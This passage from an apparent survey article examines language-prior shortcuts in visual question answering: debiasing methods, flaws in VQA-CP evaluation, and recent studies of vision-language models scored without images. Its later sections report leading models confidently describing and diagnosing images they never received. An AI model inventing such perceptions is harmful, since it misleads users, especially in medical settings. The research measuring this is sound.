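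Wu and Mooney's SCR (self-critical reasoning) followed in the same year. *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) describes it as another method that uses gradients to measure how much each object contributes to the correct answer and pushes the resulting ranking of objects towards the human ranking. KV and Mittal (2020) note in *Reducing Language Biases in Visual Question Answering with Visually-Grounded Question Encoder* that the human data can be attention maps or written explanations of the answer. SCR scored 49.17% with the maps and 49.45% with the explanations, compared with 48.47% for a version without either.

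### Hiding the object or the word

Chen and colleagues changed the training data instead. Their method, CSS (counterfactual samples synthesizing), creates new examples in which something essential is missing. For images, it works like this:

1. Find the objects whose names are closest in meaning to the nouns in the question and answer.
2. Use gradients to calculate how much each of them contributes to the probability of the correct answer.
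3. Hide the most important ones. Each object's share is the exponential of its contribution divided by the sum of these exponentials, and the program hides the smallest set whose shares add up to more than 65%.
4. Show the model only the objects from this set, together with the question. If the correct answer is among its top predictions, that answer becomes wrong for the picture in which they are hidden.

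Suppose the contributions in a picture of a green banana are 2.0 for the banana, 0.8 for the plate and 0.2 for the table. The banana's share is e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.8 + e^0.2), or about 68%, so the program hides only the banana. The new example has the same question, but its target is zero for every answer, including "green". Chen and colleagues write this target as "not green".

Altering a picture of a yellow banana likewise produces a new example with the target "not yellow". A model that answers "yellow" from the question alone does well on the original picture but badly on the altered one, so training rewards the shortcut less.

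CSS alters questions in the same way, by hiding the most important word that isn't part of the question type. "What colour is the banana?" loses "banana", and the target again becomes "not green" if the model can find the answer from "What colour is the" and "banana" alone. CSS worked best when it altered the image in half of the cases and the question in the other half.

CSS raised the accuracy of plain UpDn on VQA-CP v2 only from 39.68% to 41.16%. It often helped more when combined with other methods, raising the product of experts from 39.86% to 48.32% and learned-mixin +H from 52.45% to 58.95%, although RUBi gained only 1.4 points. When Chen and colleagues combined SCR with learned-mixin +H, accuracy kept falling from the start of training.

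CSS was also tested on human rewordings of questions, with training and test data split as in VQA-CP. Adding it to learned-mixin +H raised the share of individual wordings answered correctly from 51.68% to 55.04%, and the share of questions answered correctly in all four wordings from 29.11% to 31.17%. The second share was about 56–57% of the first both with and without CSS, so the model became more accurate but hardly more consistent.

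### The scores and the trade-off

The table shows UpDn's scores with and without each method, in per cent. The last column comes from separate training runs on VQA v2, whose training and test answers have similar frequencies. Most of the scores are from a comparison by Niu and colleagues. Chen and colleagues reported the scores for the product of experts, RUBi and the last two rows, having run these methods themselves. The LPF scores are from Liang and colleagues.

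| Method | VQA-CP v2, all | VQA-CP v2, yes/no | VQA-CP v2, other | VQA v2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.74 | 42.27 | 46.05 | 63.48 |
| Adversarial regularisation | 41.17 | 65.49 | 35.48 | 62.75 |
| Product of experts | 39.86 | 41.96 | 46.25 | – |
| Learned-mixin | 48.78 | 72.78 | 45.58 | 63.26 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 52.01 | 72.58 | 46.97 | 56.35 |
| RUBi | 45.23 | 64.85 | 44.11 | 50.56 |
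| LPF, γ = 1 | 51.57 | 87.33 | 43.61 | 62.63 |
| LPF, γ = 5 | 55.34 | 88.61 | 46.57 | 55.01 |
| CF-VQA | 49.74 | 74.81 | 45.19 | 63.73 |
| HINT | 46.73 | 67.27 | 45.88 | 63.38 |
| SCR | 49.45 | 72.36 | 48.02 | 62.20 |
| Learned-mixin +H, second run | 52.45 | 69.81 | 45.54 | 61.64 |
| Learned-mixin +H with CSS | 58.95 | 84.37 | 48.21 | 59.91 |

Every method except the product of experts raised accuracy on yes/no questions by more than 20 points. None raised accuracy on "other" questions by more than about 2 points, and several lowered it.

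Most methods also lowered accuracy on VQA v2. This can happen even if a method works as intended, because the prior is useful when the picture is unclear. Suppose that a test has 100 photographs of bananas, that the colour is visible in 80 of them, and that the model gets all of those right. For the other 20 it has to guess. If the clear and unclear photographs have the same mix of colours, the number of correct answers depends on the guess:

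| Guess when the colour is not visible | Test with 90% yellow | Test with 90% green |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yellow" | 98 | 82 |
| Either colour at random | 90 | 90 |
| Always "green" | 82 | 98 |

A model that no longer follows the prior gains 8 points on the reversed test and loses 8 on the ordinary one, although it uses the clear photographs equally well in both tests. A method can also overcorrect for the prior. LPF with γ = 5 gives the green bananas in training thousands of times the total weight of the yellow ones, which pushes the model towards guessing "green". LPF's results are consistent with this, since raising γ from 1 to 5 added 3.8 points on VQA-CP v2 and lost 7.6 on VQA v2.

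Clark and colleagues suggest another cause. The main model learns little from examples that the bias model already answers correctly, which effectively shrinks its training data, and some of those examples could have taught it to recognise things in images.

The size of the loss is uncertain because it varies between implementations. For learned-mixin +H, the two VQA v2 scores in the table differ by more than 5 points. RUBi lowered UpDn's VQA v2 score by 13 points when Chen and colleagues ran it, but Cadene and colleagues had reported a loss of only 1.9 points with their own base model.

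Some methods avoided the drop in accuracy on VQA v2. CF-VQA scored about 0.3 points higher there than plain UpDn, and the method of KV and Mittal scored about 0.6 points higher, though gains this small show little more than that the two methods did no harm on that dataset. KV and Mittal's method replaces the question encoder instead of changing the training loss. For each word, the new encoder searches the image for matching objects and mixes their features into the word's vector, so "banana" has a different vector when the banana is green. With this encoder, UpDn scored 48.75% on VQA-CP v2 and 64.04% on VQA v2.

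## Did those training methods make models use the image?

For the most part, nobody has shown that these training methods made models use the image. Their gains on VQA-CP v2 came mostly on yes/no questions, where a model can improve without using the image any better. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found three flaws in how researchers used the dataset. The gains mostly disappeared on other tests, though some smaller ones remained.

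### Guessing the rare answer

In VQA-CP, the answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in training. Suppose that "no" is right for 90% of the "Is there a" questions in training and for 10% in the test. A program that never sees an image can count the training answers to each question type and then choose each answer with a probability proportional to 1/frequency. Here "yes" gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and "no" gets 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1, so the program says "yes" 90% of the time. Its expected accuracy on the test is

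0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

Teney and colleagues built this program, and it answered 83.25% of the real yes/no questions correctly. The best published method in their comparison got 72.78%. LPF and the combination of CSS with learned-mixin +H reached 84–89%, but since random guessing gets 83%, scores that high are not evidence that the models use the image.

Debiasing methods rarely invert the frequencies this explicitly. But many penalise the answer that can be guessed from the question alone, and a yes/no question has only one other answer. If a method penalises "no" heavily enough, the model answers "yes" whatever the picture shows. Methods that use the question type directly, such as learned-mixin, come even closer to exploiting the split, because the split was based on question type.

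Teney and colleagues also tried two simple changes to UpDn. One masks the top answer, so that the model always gives its second choice. The other pairs each training question with an image from a different question and penalises the model for still predicting the correct answer:

L = L_VQA(question, own image) + λ × p(correct answer | question, random image)

If the model gives "yellow" a probability of 90% when a question about a banana comes with a picture of a bus, the penalty is 0.9λ. These are the scores, in per cent:

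| Method | Held-out VQA-CP training questions | VQA-CP test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses, training frequencies | 37.62 | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 31.98 |
| Random guesses, inverted frequencies | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 27.52 |
| UpDn | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 59.93 |
| UpDn, top answer masked | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 31.84 |
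| UpDn, random images, λ = 5 | 59.28 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 | 59.22 |
| UpDn, random images, λ = 12 | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 57.24 |

Masking a model's top answer, so that it gave its second choice, nearly doubled its yes/no score without improving its use of the image. Masking also halved the score on "other" questions, where the second choice is seldom right.

A simple classifier can identify from the question whether the answer should be yes/no, a number or something else, with more than 99% accuracy. A combined method could therefore guess answers to the first two kinds of question using inverted frequencies and use UpDn with λ = 5 for the rest. Based on the scores above, it would get about 57% on VQA-CP v2 while ignoring the image for about 44% of the questions.

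Peng and colleagues unintentionally provided another example. They trained models on questions with the question type moved to the end ("the flower what color is") and tested them on normal questions. LXMERT's score on VQA-CP v2 rose from 43.29% to 53.66%, mostly because its yes/no score rose from 46.37% to 75.21%. But their question-only model also improved, from 21.37% to 27.80%. When they reversed the whole word order in training, the question-only model's yes/no score rose from 41.01% to 66.02%. That model receives no image, so its gains must come from changes in how it handles the question.

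### Choosing settings on the test set

Researchers normally use a validation set, separate from the test set, to choose a method's settings and decide when to stop training. VQA-CP doesn't have one, and almost everyone used the test set instead. In the table above, someone choosing between plain UpDn, λ = 5 and λ = 12 would pick λ = 12 based on the test set, but plain UpDn based on held-out training questions.

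An out-of-distribution test is supposed to simulate a change that nobody knows in advance. Using the test set to choose λ or the stopping point reveals the direction of that change, even if the method itself assumes nothing about it. Because random guesses can beat a trained model on yes/no questions, a model may score best early in training, before it has learned much.

Si and colleagues later measured how the data used for model selection affected results for SSL, a method that uses an additional training task to balance the data. On their VQA-VS dataset, SSL beat plain UpDn by 0.24 points when they selected both models on the out-of-distribution test sets, but was 1.18 points worse when they used ordinary validation data.

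### Testing two different copies

Researchers usually checked that a method hadn't lowered ordinary accuracy by using it to train a second model on VQA v2 and testing that model there. The second model may behave quite differently from the one that did well on VQA-CP.

Suppose a method teaches a model to prefer whichever answer is rarer in training. If 90% of the answers in the training data are "no", the model learns to say "yes", and it fails on questions from the same source. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, there is no rarer answer, so the method does no harm. VQA v2 is much closer to balanced than VQA-CP.

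Teney and colleagues therefore held out 8,000 training questions from VQA-CP and tested the same trained model on both those questions and the test set. With λ = 12, UpDn lost 10.5 points on the held-out questions. After retraining on VQA v2, it lost only 2.7 points, so the VQA v2 scores in the previous section may understate how much some debiasing methods reduce accuracy on questions like those they were trained on.

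### Does it matter which regions people marked?

HINT and SCR seemed more likely to improve visual grounding, because they train a model to rely on the image regions that people consider relevant. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether they did in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* by giving the methods the wrong regions.

For one version, they replaced each region's human importance score s with 1 − s. If people gave the banana 0.8 and the fruit stand 0.3, the model now learned to rank the stand (0.7) above the banana (0.2). For two other versions, they used random scores, which either stayed fixed or changed every time the model went through the data. The scores are averages over five runs, in per cent:

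| Regions used in training | HINT, VQA-CP v2 | SCR, VQA-CP v2 | HINT, VQA v2 | SCR, VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CP v2, the choice of regions made no significant difference. The versions of HINT with wrong regions and the normal version were both right or both wrong on about 90–92% of questions, compared with about 84% for plain UpDn and the normal version.

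Human regions did have some effect on grounding. Shrestha and colleagues checked whether the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three that people considered most relevant. HINT and SCR passed this check more often with human regions than with wrong ones. Even so, only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's passed.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, which makes a model fit its training data less closely. They argue that HINT and SCR disrupt training enough for the model to lose the language prior, which raises accuracy on VQA-CP and lowers it on VQA v2. Accuracy on the VQA-CP training set was 84.0% for plain UpDn, 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR.

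The drop in training accuracy is weak evidence on its own. Plain UpDn scored 83.4% on the VQA v2 training questions but 64.4% on the validation questions, so it had memorised a lot. A method that improved the model's use of the image might also reduce that memorisation. The loss of about 3 points on the validation questions is harder to reconcile with better use of the image.

To test their explanation, Shrestha and colleagues added a term to the loss that uses neither the image regions nor any human data:

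L = L(p, correct answers) + L(p, 0)

Here p contains the predicted probabilities, and the second term treats every answer as wrong, including the correct one. The model scored 48.2% on VQA-CP v2 when this term was applied to all the training data and 48.9% when it was applied to a fixed 1%.

It isn't obvious why this works. Suppose "yellow" is right for 90% of the questions about bananas and "green" for 10%. For a model that looks only at the question, the combined loss is smallest when "yellow" has a probability of 45% and "green" 5%, so the model would still answer "yellow". The gain may come from a temporary effect of training. The second term pushes each score down in proportion to its current probability, so at first it pushes "yellow" down nine times as hard as "green". A short period of training could therefore weaken the prior before the model settles again.

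Teney and colleagues noticed that methods using human attention maps may have another advantage, because the questions with such maps have answer frequencies closer to the VQA-CP test set than to the training set as a whole. This might help explain why even wrong regions worked. It can't be the only explanation, because treating all answers as wrong also scored 48.5% when applied to a new random 1% of the data in every pass.

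### Several shortcuts at once

A model that really used the image more should also do better when other shortcuts fail. Si and colleagues tested this on the nine out-of-distribution sets in VQA-VS. SMRL is the small model on which Cadene and colleagues developed RUBi. The scores are percentages:

| Model | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-VS, ordinary test | VQA-VS, question-type set | VQA-VS, average of nine sets |
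|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 41.57 | 65.20 | 32.43 | 46.80 |
| UpDn with learned-mixin +H | 52.01 | 56.89 | 33.36 | 45.85 |
| UpDn with LPF, γ = 1 | 52.07 | 62.73 | 29.92 | 45.03 |
| UpDn with LPF, γ = 5 | 55.67 | 54.72 | 28.51 | 43.31 |
| UpDn with SSL | 57.59 | 64.81 | 31.41 | 45.62 |
| SMRL | 37.23 | 62.03 | 27.33 | 42.65 |
| SMRL with RUBi | 48.08 | 59.09 | 21.79 | 38.73 |

Every method raised the VQA-CP score by 10 to 16 points and lowered the VQA-VS average by 1 to 4 points. Only learned-mixin +H improved on the question-type set, and by less than a point, even though that set breaks much the same link as VQA-CP. Making LPF stronger raised the VQA-CP score but lowered the VQA-VS score.

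The result also depended on the bias model's input. When the bias model received the whole question instead of the question type, learned-mixin +H improved on five of the sets that involve keywords, but by at most 0.8 points, and it got worse on the question-type set. When the bias model received only the image, none of the nine scores improved.

Models gain less from inverting the training answer frequencies on VQA-VS, because its test frequencies are not simply the inverse of the training ones. Selecting models on ordinary validation data also favours models that follow the prior. Both factors could make the methods look worse than they do on VQA-CP. But if the models had learned to use the image better, rare answers should have become easier, and neither factor explains why they didn't.

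Dancette and colleagues found much the same on VQA-CE, their set of counterexamples to simple rules. Most methods lowered accuracy on the full validation set without significantly improving it on the counterexamples. *General Greedy De-bias Learning* (2021) reports that RUBi did worse than plain UpDn on GQA-OOD, which tests rare answers. GQA's standard training set is already balanced, so a question-only branch may have little bias to remove.

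LXMERT, pretrained on a large collection of images and text, averaged 53.70% on the nine VQA-VS sets without any debiasing method. It beat all the UpDn versions on every set, although several of those versions beat it on VQA-CP v2.

### What survived

"Other" questions are a better test than yes/no questions because they are much harder to guess. When trained and tested only on these, some methods still improved on VQA-CP:

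| Method | Change on the VQA-CP test | Change on held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random images, λ = 4 | +1.99 | −2.25 |
| Gradient supervision | +1.37 | +1.36 |
| Unshuffling | +4.73 | −0.76 |

Teney and colleagues think the random-image method may bring a real improvement at moderate settings, but it lost about as much on ordinary questions as it gained on the test. The evidence is stronger for gradient supervision, which learns from pairs of similar examples with different answers, because both scores rose. Unshuffling gained the most, but it works best on VQA-CP when it is given the question types that define the split.

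Some methods can be used without knowing the shortcut in advance. Learning from failure trains a second model to exaggerate easy patterns and gives more weight to examples that this model gets wrong. Spectral decoupling penalises scores that move far from a chosen value, which keeps the easiest feature from dominating. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared these and five other methods on GQA, using UpDn and giving every group of questions equal weight. UpDn scored 44.8% without a method, 45.1% with learning from failure and 46.9% with spectral decoupling. RUBi scored 24.1%, but their version received labels for the groups instead of the question, so this result is weak evidence about the original. They also ran each model only once on GQA, so a gain of 2 points is uncertain.

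The best defence of visual grounding methods is Reich and Schultz's *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024). They argue that earlier tests were unfair because the object detector often missed what the question was about. In their GQA experiments, the detector's output contained all the relevant information for only about 30% of training questions. If the detector labels a cow as something else, the model can't learn to rely on the cow when answering.

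They therefore added or corrected the relevant objects in the training data, using GQA's annotations. The test images still went through the ordinary detector. The scores below are for UpDn on out-of-distribution questions for which the detector found everything relevant:

| Method | Ordinary training data (%) | Corrected training data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 62.54 |
| HINT | 54.83 | 64.17 |
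| SCR | 56.13 | 64.34 |
| Matching attention to marked regions | 55.25 | 66.17 |
| VisFIS | 57.60 | 68.84 |

VisFIS combines several ways of training a model to rely on the right regions. With corrected data, it scored 66.40% when the program marked every object whose location was roughly right, and 68.84% when the program marked only those whose identity was also right. The choice of regions therefore mattered, which differs from what Shrestha and colleagues found with random regions. This suggests that grounding methods can work if the input is good enough.

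However, the corrections alone added 6.6 points, more than any method added on top of them. The corrections also require detailed annotations that most datasets don't have. Reich and Schultz found no consistent benefit on questions written by people, possibly because the available annotations covered only 80 kinds of object.

Researchers still use VQA-CP despite the criticism. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) calls the two versions of VQA-CP the main benchmarks for studying bias in VQA. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports 71.33% on VQA-CP v2 with LXMERT, far above the model's score without debiasing, and uses VQA v2 to measure ordinary accuracy. A high overall score after debiasing is not enough to show that a model uses the image.

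Much of this work still concerns answer classifiers. *QIRL* (2025) targets conventional VQA models, partly because large models are difficult to deploy, although it notes that large models have language bias too. Subtracting the prior, or otherwise correcting for it, is easier to apply to VLMs because it doesn't require retraining. *Unleashing the Potentials of Likelihood Composition for Multi-modal Language Models* (2024), for example, estimates a model's prior by running the model on the question without the image, much as CF-VQA does. VQA-CP is a poor test for VLMs because those trained on VQA v2 may already have seen its test questions and answers.

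### What a valid out-of-distribution test requires

The people who develop a method must not know how the answers will shift. This is hard to guarantee once a test is public, since someone could also design a method to suit the nine sets in VQA-VS. Testing on many different shifts makes it harder to design a method for the test, because a trick that helps with one shift may hurt with another. Teney and colleagues recommend testing on shifts that range from ordinary to extreme, and on pairs of examples in which a small change to the image or question changes the answer.

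Researchers also need a separate validation set, but they disagree about what should be in it. GQA-OOD's validation set has the same kind of shift as its test set. Si and colleagues object that nobody would have such data in real use, and select models on ordinary data instead. But a method that gives up some ordinary accuracy for robustness will look worse under that rule. Validating on one kind of shift and testing on another would avoid this problem without revealing the test set's shift during selection.

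Finally, developers have to evaluate the same trained model on both the ordinary and the out-of-distribution test. For VQA-CP, this means holding out some training questions for the ordinary test, as Teney and colleagues did, instead of retraining on VQA v2. Even a model that improves on both tests may not have better visual grounding. If a method is supposed to teach a model which image regions to use, its developers should also train a version with random regions and check that the gain disappears.

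## How well do current models score when the image is withheld?

GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of late 2025, correctly answered 32–50% of the questions in three image benchmarks without the images, and 62–81% with them (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, *Mirage*, March 2026). All three models now have successors.

Testing answer classifiers without the image meant training question-only models, but a VLM needs no retraining because testers can send it the question alone. The VLM's score is harder to interpret, however, because a correct answer may come from general knowledge, clues in the answer options, or memorization of the question from the training data.

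### Benchmarks that language models can answer

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports the scores of 22 language models on six image benchmarks with the images withheld. The best model, GeminiPro, averaged 41.4%, compared with 18.7% for random guessing. Some questions contain their own answer, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?", and others require only general knowledge, such as the capital of Nebraska. In ScienceQA, 57.2% of the questions were answered correctly by at least six of eight language models.

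Another possible cause is contamination, where a benchmark's questions and answers end up in a model's training data. Sphinx-X-MoE, a VLM, scored 43.6% without images on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, and only 44.8% with them. Mixtral, the language model it was built on, scored 25.7% on its own. The paper treats this 17.9-point gap as a sign that test questions leaked into the multimodal training data. But Mixtral scored 35.1% when the prompt included two worked examples, which make a model less likely to refuse or to answer in the wrong format. About half of the gap may therefore not be due to leaked questions.

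The paper's remedy was a new benchmark, MMStar. A program first discarded every question that more than two of eight language models answered correctly, and people then selected 1,500 of the rest. The threshold allows for some lucky guesses, but if all eight models guessed independently at random, the program would still discard about 32% of questions with four options.

### Descriptions of missing images

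Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates and satellite pictures, and sent them to models without any image. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. A reply that did neither counted as a mirage, their term for a confident description of an image the model never received.

All the leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered as if they had seen the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. Asked which tissue a slide showed, with no slide provided, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

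The measure is slightly too broad, because any reply GPT-5 did not flag counts as a mirage, even an empty one. The rates also apply to models that developers access directly. In the ordinary chat apps, the models detected the missing image more often, unless the message included a line such as "Number of attachments: 1". That line falsely states that an image exists, so a model that answers as if there were one is partly following its instructions. Asadi and colleagues used a similar line when they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each. Most of the answers were diseases, with heart attacks and skin cancers among the most common.

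*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces this behaviour to training. As in the earlier example with yellow bananas, a model can remove most of its training loss without using the image. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or unrelated images, so training never penalises the model for answering them.

Ahmed and colleagues tested ten open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B, with black images and with real images that didn't match the question. Their judge also knew what each image showed, so it didn't count a correct description of the wrong image as a mirage. The models still produced mirages in 45–88% of cases. After the models were trained on such images with the instruction to decline, the rate fell to 3–18%, but they sometimes declined valid images too. One model, trained four times, declined 3.5–25% of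 valid images, depending on the run.

### The mirage score and the role of chance

A model that invents an image can still choose the right answer. Asadi and colleagues therefore ran four models (the three above and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks with and without the images and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without the image / accuracy with the image

Without the image, each model averaged between 70% and 80%. Benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

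This ratio counts lucky guesses as if the model had known the answer. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, and that a guess is right with probability c. Its accuracy is then

a = k + (1 − k) × c, so k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Dividing the k without images by the k with images gives a score corrected for chance:

corrected score = (a_without − c) / (a_with − c)

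A model with 60% accuracy without images and 80% with them has a mirage score of 75% in any format, but the corrected score depends on the number of options:

| Format | Chance | Known without the image | Known with the image | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 50% | 20% | 60% | 33% |
| Five options | 20% | 50% | 75% | 67% |

On yes/no questions, even a model that reads every image perfectly and guesses at random without one has a mirage score of 50%. Asadi and colleagues also emphasise that every model's accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy it gained from them. This is unsurprising for VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark from which they used 430 yes/no questions, because guessing gives about 50% and the images can add at most another 50 points.

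For three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues report how many questions each model answered without images. These counts allow a corrected score for real models. MicroVQA contains questions about microscope images and MedXpertQA-MM questions for medical experts. According to Asadi and colleagues, both have five options per question and their version of MMMU-Pro has four. The numbers are percentages:

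| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
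| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |

The correction lowers the scores by 11 to 22 points, but they remain well above zero, so the models could answer many of these questions from the text. Gemini 3 Pro depended least on the text and was the most accurate with images. Its mirage scores of 47% and 49% contradict the claim that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding images. The counts and that claim may be based on different runs.

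The corrected score assumes that a model without an image guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, but a model that declines to answer can score below chance. Such refusals could explain part of Gemini 3 Pro's low accuracy without images.

### Questions with almost nothing to guess

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, where models wrote out their answers and a language model judged them. They took 540 images and their questions from 21 public benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each image, three based partly on the original question and one on the image alone. Six open models answered 40–69% of the original questions correctly with the image but only 5–9% without it. Across all the questions, accuracy without images was between about 1% and 9%.

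This suggests that high scores without images depend heavily on the benchmark. Ahmed and colleagues likewise found that images added from 1 to 77 points of accuracy, depending on the subject. The results from the six models don't refute *Mirage*, though, because those models were much smaller than the ones Asadi and colleagues tested and may have known fewer of the answers. Singla and colleagues didn't test any proprietary model without images.

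When given images, all eleven models Singla and colleagues tested did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Scores on these ranged from 10.0% for Phi-4 Multimodal to 42.0% for Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 69.3% on the original questions. Singla and colleagues take this drop as a sign that models rely on the wording of the original questions. Their own test without images makes that unlikely, at least for the open models, since the original wording alone was enough for only 5–9% of the answers. The new questions may instead be harder. They may also be less reliable, since human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers Gemini wrote for them.

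### Guessing, contamination and hidden patterns

To find questions that don't need the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with sending the question without mentioning that the image was missing. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

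They suggest that a model that behaves as if it had an image can use hidden patterns in a benchmark that it doesn't use when guessing openly. However, the comparison covers only GPT-5.1, and the instruction to guess also asked the model to write down its reason. Ismithdeen and colleagues found that changes to instructions alone can shift a model's accuracy by several points. Whatever the cause, a benchmark designer who tells models to guess may miss many questions that they can answer without the image.

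Some of the hidden patterns may come from contamination. VQA-RAD, for example, takes its images and cases from a public online medical database. Gemini 3 Pro also scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM without images when the prompt included the benchmark's name. This suggests that it had learned something about these benchmarks in training, though not necessarily the answers to the test questions. The standard prompts in *Mirage* included the name, so scores might be lower without it.

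A model can also learn such patterns without having seen any test questions. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. The model beat every leading VLM in their comparison on a private test set and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data probably did not include the benchmark.

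The comparison favours the small model, which was trained on questions from the same source. The question-only model of 2015 also beat people, but they couldn't see the pictures, whereas these radiologists could see the X-rays. The result is strong evidence that the wording of ReXVQA's questions and options gives away many answers, but not that the leading VLMs used the same clues. Asadi and colleagues recommend private benchmarks to protect against contamination. Keeping the questions private would not by itself have prevented their small model's high score, because the private questions followed the same patterns as the public ones.

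### Removing every question that a model guessed

Since new benchmarks soon end up in training data too, Asadi and colleagues also propose a way to clean existing ones, called B-Clean:

1. Run each model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove every question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Test the models on the remaining questions with images.

(An optional step also removes questions that a specially trained text-only model can answer, but Asadi and colleagues didn't use it here.) With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed about three quarters of each benchmark. The scores are percentages:

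| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before cleaning | 1,042 | 2,000 | 1,730 |
| Questions after cleaning | 240 | 514 | 428 |
| GPT-5.1, before → after | 61.5 → 15.4 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, before → after | 63.5 → 22.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, before → after | 68.8 → 23.2 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

Many of the removed questions may have been lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on

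1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

of the questions, and with four options on about 58%. Every additional model removes more, so ten guessers with five options would eliminate about 89% of a benchmark that nobody can answer from the text. It would be less wasteful to ask each question several times with the options in a different order. A random guesser would get a question with five options right three times in a row only 0.8% of the time.

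Cleaning also leaves a harder set of questions. If a benchmark asks for the colour of many bananas, B-Clean removes the questions about yellow bananas and keeps those about green ones, because the models answer "yellow" without a picture. B-Clean is also more likely to keep questions with a wrong answer key. Suppose that 5% of MicroVQA's keys are wrong and that models match them only by chance. About 51% of the questions with wrong keys would remain, compared with 23% of all questions, so their share would rise from 5% to about 11%.

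GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. This doesn't mean that images made the model worse than a random guesser, because B-Clean keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image. If the model ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers, it would score 0%. Some answers vary between runs, so its score without images would probably be a little higher. Running the models on the cleaned questions a second time without images would measure this baseline.

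A program could outscore all three models on the cleaned MicroVQA without using the images. The models' answers from the first step are all wrong on the remaining questions, so the program could rule those answers out and choose at random from the other options. As long as at least one model had named an option, at most four of the five would be left, and the program would be right at least 25% of the time, which is more than any of the three models scored with images. VQA-CP has the same weakness, since a model can raise its score there by avoiding its usual answer.

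Asadi and colleagues stress that the cleaned scores are valid only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. Even these comparisons are uncertain. Cleaning changed the order of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two benchmarks, but the two models were then only about ten questions apart on MedXpertQA-MM and five on MMMU-Pro.

The MMMU-Pro result may be the most informative. All three models had failed all 428 remaining questions without the image but answered 67–73% of them correctly with it, so they must have used the images for most of their correct answers.

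### Changing the image instead of removing it

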